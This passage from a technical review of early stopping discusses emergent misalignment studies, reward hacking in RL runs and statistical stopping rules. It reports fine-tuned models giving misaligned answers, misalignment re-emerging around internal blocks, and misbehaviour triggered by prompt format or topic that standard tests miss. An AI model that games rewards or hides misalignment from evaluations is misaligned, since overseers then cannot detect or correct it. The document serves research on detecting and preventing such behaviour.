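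Only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a significant gap with both seeds. Three others had one with a single seed, for a total of seven affected runs. GPT-4o was also affected, giving misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% of the time after training on secure code.

For each affected open-model run, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap. They also measured how much of the final skill at writing insecure code the model had acquired by then:

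| Model | Seed | Gap at the end of training | Latest "safe" step | Share of task skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | first | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

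In five of the seven runs, the model had at least 90% of the skill at that checkpoint, and the average was 93%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that models learn the task first and become misaligned only if training continues. They consider an aligned model worthwhile even if it has only 75% of the skill.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so the GPT-4o run used a learning rate 3% of the default instead of stopping early. The gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task. If the number of steps was the same, the run's training time, measured as learning rate times steps, was also 3% of the default.

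Early stopping worked much less well when the researchers trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the learning done, measured here by the fall in training loss. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had theirs no later than step 4, with 38.6% of the learning done on average.

The 67% success rate for medical training in the paper's abstract refers only to truthfulness, measured with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Four of six models kept their truthfulness up to a checkpoint with at least 90% of the learning done. A seventh model also became less truthful and had no safe checkpoint, and including it lowers the rate to 57%.

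### What a non-significant gap leaves open

A checkpoint counts as safe in this study if a statistical test finds no significant gap, but the test can miss a real gap when scores are noisy. With the first seed, the fully trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a gap of 1.34 points, larger than either of Qwen3-235B's gaps, but it counted as unaffected because its p-value was 0.205. Judging by that p-value, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 3.4 points.

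The way the researchers chose checkpoints makes a false pass more likely. They worked backwards from the end of training until a checkpoint passed. Suppose the last four checkpoints all have a real gap that the test detects 80% of the time. If the results are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes, and they would then select a misaligned model.

The researchers also chose each safe step after seeing that run's results, and the steps range from 8 to 36. Even the two runs of Qwen3-235B, which differed only in their random seed, had safe steps of 24 and 12. A developer who used the first run's safe step for the second run would have trained it for twice as many steps as its results supported.

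A model can also still pass one test after failing another. The second DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run was safe until step 36 on the sentence completions, but its last safe step for truthfulness was 3, when it had learned only 5.9% of the task. Across the runs on code, the model became less truthful in 13 and misaligned in 7, but both in only 5.

Schreiber and Goldstein answer some of these concerns. They repeated their classification using the share of badly misaligned completions instead of the average score, and got the same result for all 23 runs. Six of the seven affected runs remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. These checks support the claim that the affected models were misaligned at the end of training, but they provide less evidence about whether the early checkpoints were safe. The researchers advise developers to test for misalignment at intermediate checkpoints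 in every run, and don't propose a fixed stopping step.

They also tested whether early stopping had only hidden the misalignment, by giving two models system prompts designed to bring it out. When a prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code control. With prompts that mentioned code, the early-stopped model did better than the control.

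The early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time under three hostile prompts, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that early stopping prevents misalignment from forming in some models but only suppresses its expression in others. In their main discussion, they describe early-stopped models as comparable to the control under such prompts, which fits DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-235B.

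### Longer training gets around a block

If misalignment grows with continued training, another possible remedy is to block its internal cause and train for as long as the task requires. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One pass through 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%.

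They then looked for internal features that controlled the behaviour. They chose 20 features that made the original model misbehave when pushed in one direction and made the misaligned model behave better when pushed in the other. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning pushed one of these features in the misaligned direction. Across six kinds of narrow training, one setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. At similar task performance, this method reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty did.

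When training continued for several more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the blocked one didn't prevent this. A new search in the same layer found other features that could also control misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the rate of misalignment lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think the model had found other routes around the original block. The result suggests that a block tested over one pass may not hold over several, so a limit on training time could still be useful alongside it.

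### When the onset comes early

Other experiments haven't found such a useful gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on flawed medical answers and tested it every two steps. Malicious answers began to appear at steps 14 to 16, only 3% to 4% of the way through training. Invented facts appeared from step 2, and the researchers suggest using them as a warning sign. But in mathematics, invented facts increased while malicious answers stayed near zero, so the warning would have been false. The researchers did not test early stopping.

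Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw misalignment jump as soon as they began training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They looked for a matching sudden turn in the weights, which earlier work had reported, but none consistently accompanied the change in behaviour. A developer therefore can't rely on such a turn to decide when to stop training.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence against a gap between task learning and misalignment. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased steadily as training loss fell. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced clearly better alignment at the same or lower training loss.

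The choice of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Bad medical or financial advice resembles the harmful answers that the misalignment tests are meant to detect more closely than insecure code does. Schreiber and Goldstein give this explanation for their own medical results.

The general form of misalignment may also be easier to learn. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task if training includes a KL penalty, but the general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to disturbances. If so, continued training on the narrow task alone does nothing to confine the bad behaviour to that task.

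### Misalignment that standard questions miss

All these onset times depend on which questions the researchers asked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers used a system prompt to request answers as Python strings, 25% of that model's answers were misaligned, as were 22.3% of the answers from a model trained on only 20% insecure code. A stopping rule based on the standard questions would probably not have halted any of these runs.

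The topic of a prompt, as well as its format, can trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

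Later training on good examples can also hide the problem. OpenAI reports that 30 steps on 120 examples of secure code brought its misaligned model back to 0% misaligned answers. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similarly quick recovery, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the effect disappeared when they matched the lengths more closely. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. It then looked aligned on the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times as often as without it.

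Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples about privacy raised a small Llama model's rate of misaligned answers on privacy questions to 31.2%, while fine-tuning on well-behaved safety examples raised it to only 13%. The effect was mostly confined to the subject of the training data, so a general test of alignment could easily miss it.

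## Choosing when to stop and what can be certified

Many of the good stopping times discussed so far depend on the true weights, the size of the error in the signal, or results available only after the run ends. During a run, a developer can use only what they can measure at that point and what they know or assume about the problem.

### Held-out data

The usual rule is to stop when the error on held-out examples starts to rise. This doesn't require knowing the noise or the true relationship, but the model can't learn from the held-out examples, and double descent can make the rule stop too early.

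Leave-one-out cross-validation wastes less data than a separate validation set. It trains the model once per example, each time leaving that example out and then testing on it. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that for high-dimensional least squares, the average of these test errors approaches the true prediction error along the whole gradient-descent path, even if the true relationship isn't linear. Generalised cross-validation, a shortcut that needs less computation, can stay wrong on the same path no matter how much data there is.

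### Stopping at the noise level

Suppose each outcome is a true value plus noise of a known size σ. Even the true weights leave a root-mean-square training error of about σ, so a model with a lower error has probably begun to fit the noise. Under the discrepancy principle, training stops as soon as the training error falls to C·σ, where C is a safety factor slightly above 1.

In the toy run, the weights that suit raters in general, (1, 0.5), have a training loss of 0.1125. Gradient descent first gets below that level after six steps, which is also when the excess risk is lowest. The designers' ideal weights, (1, 0), have a training loss of 0.2. A rule that stops training at that loss would stop after two steps, with an intended loss of 0.033, down from 0.5 at the start. But to choose that level, the designers would have to know how badly their ideal assistant scores on flawed ratings. Repeated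 ratings of the same answer show only how much raters disagree with each other, not how far the raters as a group are from the designers.

*EarlyStopping* (2025), which describes a Python package for such rules, explains why the noise level is a good place to stop. On average, the rule stops near the point where the error from what the model hasn't learned equals the error from the noise it has fitted.

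*Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer, 2026) extends the guarantee to SGD with a constant step size on linear problems. Under conditions on the curvatures and the true weights, the expected squared error at the stopping point shrinks with the noise as fast as any method can achieve in the worst case. The random choice of examples keeps the training error somewhat above the noise level, so larger steps require a larger C. At the largest step size the theorem allows, C has to exceed 4/3. If C is only just above 1, the rule may stop much too late or not at all. The paper also cites a classical result that, in the worst case, no rule can converge to the truth without knowing the noise level. If the noise is random, some rules can converge without knowing it.

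The training error is a noisy guide to when to stop. With 10,000 examples and Gaussian noise, the average squared noise in a sample typically differs from its expected value by about 1.4%. Late in training the loss falls so slowly that a difference of this size can move the stopping point by many steps. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, reduce these fluctuations by giving less weight to errors in flat directions. Earlier versions of this idea used one degree of smoothing, and both too much and too little made training stop too soon. Nguyen and Mücke instead require the stopping test to pass at several degrees at once. They prove that this rule achieves the best possible rates without knowing how smooth the true function is, and they extend the proof to two-layer networks wide enough to be nearly linear.

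### A stopping time that depends on the inputs

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, give a rule for kernel methods that doesn't track the training error at all. It requires the noise level σ and the curvatures s₁, …, s_n, which depend only on the kernel and the training inputs. Rearranged into the notation used here, the rule stops at the last step before

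(σ²/n)·Σ min(1, s_i·ηT) > 1/(4e²·ηT)

The sum roughly counts the directions that the model has learned. A direction contributes s_i·ηT while the model is still learning it and 1 once the model has learned it. Multiplying the sum by σ²/n gives an estimate of the error from fitted noise. The right-hand side, where 4e² is about 29.6, represents the error from what the model hasn't learned yet. If σ is known, a developer can calculate the stopping time before training starts.

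Up to that time, with high probability, the mean squared error at the training inputs is at most 4/(e·ηT), or about 1.47 divided by the training time. This does bound the error in terms of training time, but it assumes that the true function belongs to the kernel's class and has length at most 1.

In one of their examples, the model learns a V-shaped function from 100 noisy points, with noise variance 1 and step size 0.25. For the simpler of their two kernels, the rule stops after ten steps, at a training time of 2.5, and the bound on the model's error is 0.59. A model that always answers zero has an error of only 0.083. The rule would need about 1,400 examples to allow enough training to bring the bound below that.

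The rule performs better in practice than its guarantee implies. In simulations with 10,000 trials per sample size, it had lower error than a rule that holds out half the data when there were more than 50 examples. It also had lower error than a rule based on Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that corrects the training error for fitted noise. Raskutti and colleagues caution that the other two rules may be more robust if the true function lies outside the assumed class.

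### Watching KL or the gradients

A KL threshold stops training when the model has moved a set distance from the starting model. The KL itself doesn't determine what the threshold should be, so developers usually take it from an earlier run. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the growth rate, abandoning a trial run if KL rises by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row. This catches unstable runs but doesn't limit total drift. A KL that grows by 1% per step would never trigger a 5% threshold, yet after 100 steps it would be 2.7 times as large. Unlike the angle-based rule, neither method weighs the movement against the gain in proxy reward.

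Other rules use the gradients that training already computes. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, calculate the cosine of the angle between the weights of the network's last layer and the change each training example would make to them. They average these cosines over a pass through the data and lower the result when a few examples have extreme values. They keep the checkpoint where this alignment score is highest, ignoring the first 10% of training.

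On CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without wrong labels, stopping by alignment gave test accuracy 0.4 percentage points higher on average than stopping with a 10% validation set. Some of that gain may come from training on the 10% of the data that validation would have held out. On the main ImageNet test, a 1% validation set did slightly better than alignment for both networks trained from scratch. The differences are mostly smaller than the spread between repeated runs. During fine-tuning of a pretrained network, alignment fell before it rose, so the stopping rule could be applied only after the initial dip. All the experiments were on image classification.

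Nearly all the training images with negative alignment in the noisy data set had wrong labels, so the method can pick out labels that conflict with the rest. A bias that all raters share creates no such conflict. If every rater rewards flattery, the labels consistently favor it, and there is no reason to expect alignment to fall as the assistant learns to flatter.

### The score has to reflect the intended objective

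Held-out data has the same weakness if the scores come from the training signal. *PragReST* (2026) saves a checkpoint at every step and selects the one with the highest training reward on newly generated examples. This keeps researchers from choosing one by hand, and the paper reports final results on separate benchmarks. But if the reward were wrong, the selected checkpoint could be the one that had exploited it best.

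*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a split in a search agent that earned points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. The agent's training score was about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a toy model to show how the choice of score changes the stopping time. Training adjusts a single weight θ to raise a surrogate reward, 1 − e^(−θ). The true reward is the surrogate minus 0.15θ, so it rises with the surrogate at first, then falls once the surrogate's slope drops below 0.15.

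They simulated 400 runs with noisy evaluations and stopped each run after four evaluations without improvement:

| Stopping rule | Average stopping step | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the true reward | 9.2 | 0.560 |
| Stop on the surrogate | 19.0 | 0.547 |
| Train for 60 steps | 60 | 0.449 |

The highest possible true reward is 0.565. Stopping on the surrogate loses very little of it here, because the true reward is nearly flat around its peak and the noise hides the surrogate's last small gains. With a larger penalty it would lose far more. If the penalty is 0.45θ, the true reward peaks at 0.19 after about two steps. The surrogate hasn't changed, so a rule based on it still stops at around step 19, where the true reward is about −0.2, lower than the untrained model's 0.

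Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a real run, in which they trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model to handle requests when the necessary tool is temporarily missing. Its score on a public tool-use benchmark peaked at step 15, while its score on held-out examples of the training task kept rising until step 35. Each benchmark score came from a single evaluation, so the exact peak is uncertain. The researchers advise developers to choose checkpoints using held-out data and the score they ultimately care about.

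### Ending runs after repeated falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds an early-stopping rule to the software that shares processors between training jobs. When a job's score on an external evaluation falls twice in a row, the rule ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and gives its processors to other jobs.

They tested it in a simulator with 200 jobs, about 80% of them RLHF. In about 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked somewhere between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, as it does in reward hacking. In the rest, the score kept improving, apart from noise. The rule saw a score after every 15% of a run:

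| Rule | Share of stopped jobs that were hacking | Share of hacking jobs stopped | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the evaluation | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of healthy RLHF jobs, but a rule that stops every RLHF job would then score 100%. The figures make sense if the healthy total includes the other kinds of job. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, the false-stop rate for the two-fall rule would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

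Noisier evaluations made the rule less reliable. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, it stopped 88.9% of hacking jobs and had a false-stop rate of 7.2%. At 0.12, the figures were 69.6% and 14.0%. Requiring four falls made the rule almost useless, because most runs ended fewer than four evaluations after the peak.

The simulated curves are also biased in the rule's favour, because all the healthy RLHF runs improve until the end and so rarely have two falls in a row. If a healthy run levelled off, noise alone would determine whether each score was higher or lower than the last. Any three successive scores would then have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and the chance of a false stop over seven evaluations would be 60%. Zhang and colleagues say that the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training runs.

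Some evidence comes from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when a detector found signs of reward hacking. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above those of a model trained with a KL penalty.

### What a test can certify

A held-out test can also give a guarantee. Suppose a checkpoint's true mean score is μ, and m fresh, independent cases give it scores x between 0 and 1. For any positive number s, the probability that the average score is too high by ε or more is at most

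e^(−smε) × (the mean of e^(s(x − μ)))^m

Because the scores span a range of at most 1, the mean in brackets is at most e^(s²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. Setting s = 4ε gives the tightest bound on the whole expression, e^(−2mε²). The same bound applies to an average that is too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mε²).

If a developer tests K checkpoints on the same cases, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most K times as large. (K is now a number of checkpoints, no longer the intended loss.) Setting 2K·e^(−2mε²) equal to δ gives the margin that holds for all K checkpoints at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

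ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m))

With 100 checkpoints, 2,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.046, only 0.016 wider than for a single checkpoint. It holds for all 100 at once, so the developer can look at every score before picking a checkpoint. If the developer picks the one with the highest measured score, its true score is at most 0.091 below the highest true score among the 100. Small differences in measured score are therefore weak evidence that one checkpoint is better than another. In one run in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the checkpoint with the best validation score succeeded on 61.2% of the final test tasks and the last checkpoint on 61.9%, each with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point.

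The test cases have to be new. If the developer changes the training in response to the scores, later checkpoints depend on the old cases and have to be tested on new ones. Small tests give wide margins of error. For the 240 sentence openings that Schreiber and Goldstein used at about 40 checkpoints, the margin on the gap between two models would be about 2.5 points out of 10, which is larger than five of the seven gaps they found at the end of training.

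The margin holds for any network, optimiser and number of steps. The stability bound of 2G²·ηT/n assumes a smooth, convex loss, which large networks don't have. The full-batch theorem, which needed 22 million examples for the rated assistant's filter, makes the same assumption.

But a test result applies only to the score measured and the kind of inputs sampled. The heart classifier that failed when researchers swapped the X-ray views would have passed a test on X-rays that kept the original link between view and diagnosis. If experts grade 2,000 of the assistant's answers, the result covers the gap between raters and designers only on questions of that kind. The designers would need a separate sample of requests for personal advice to learn how the assistant handles them.

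Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a failure never appears in 2,000 cases, the developer can conclude only that its rate is below about 1 in 260, allowing for 100 checkpoints. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 7.6 million cases without a failure. The cap of e^(ηT) on how much more likely any output can become covers even failures nobody has observed, but it doesn't apply to neural networks.

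KL lies between the two. It can be measured for any network. Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most ½, so Mroueh's bound limits the change in the mean score to √(KL/2). For example, a KL of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 0.1. For an agent that takes many steps, the bound requires the total KL over whole episodes. Chen and colleagues warn that the average KL per token on the training responses is a different quantity.

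The table sets out what a developer can conclude from each quantity, with B the longest gradient, G the steepest slope of the loss, M its smoothness and d the displacement:

| Logged quantity | What it bounds | Assumption required |
|---|---|---|
| Training time ηT | Displacement, at most B·ηT | Plain gradient descent with gradients no longer than B |
| Training time ηT and number of examples n | Expected gap between training and population loss, at most 2G²·ηT/n | Convex, smooth loss and small steps |
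| Training time ηT | Probability of any output, at most e^(ηT) times its starting value | Training adjusts probabilities directly; rewards between 0 and 1 |
| Fall in training loss | Squared displacement, at most 2ηT times the fall | Full-batch gradient descent with steps no larger than 1/M |
| Displacement d | Change in the output for an input x, at most d·‖x‖ | Linear model; the bound is far looser for networks |
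| KL from the starting model | Change in any mean score between 0 and 1, at most √(KL/2) | An accurate estimate of total KL, on the same kind of prompts |
| Held-out score on m cases | True mean score, within √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m)) | Fresh, independent cases from the inputs that matter, graded by the intended standard |
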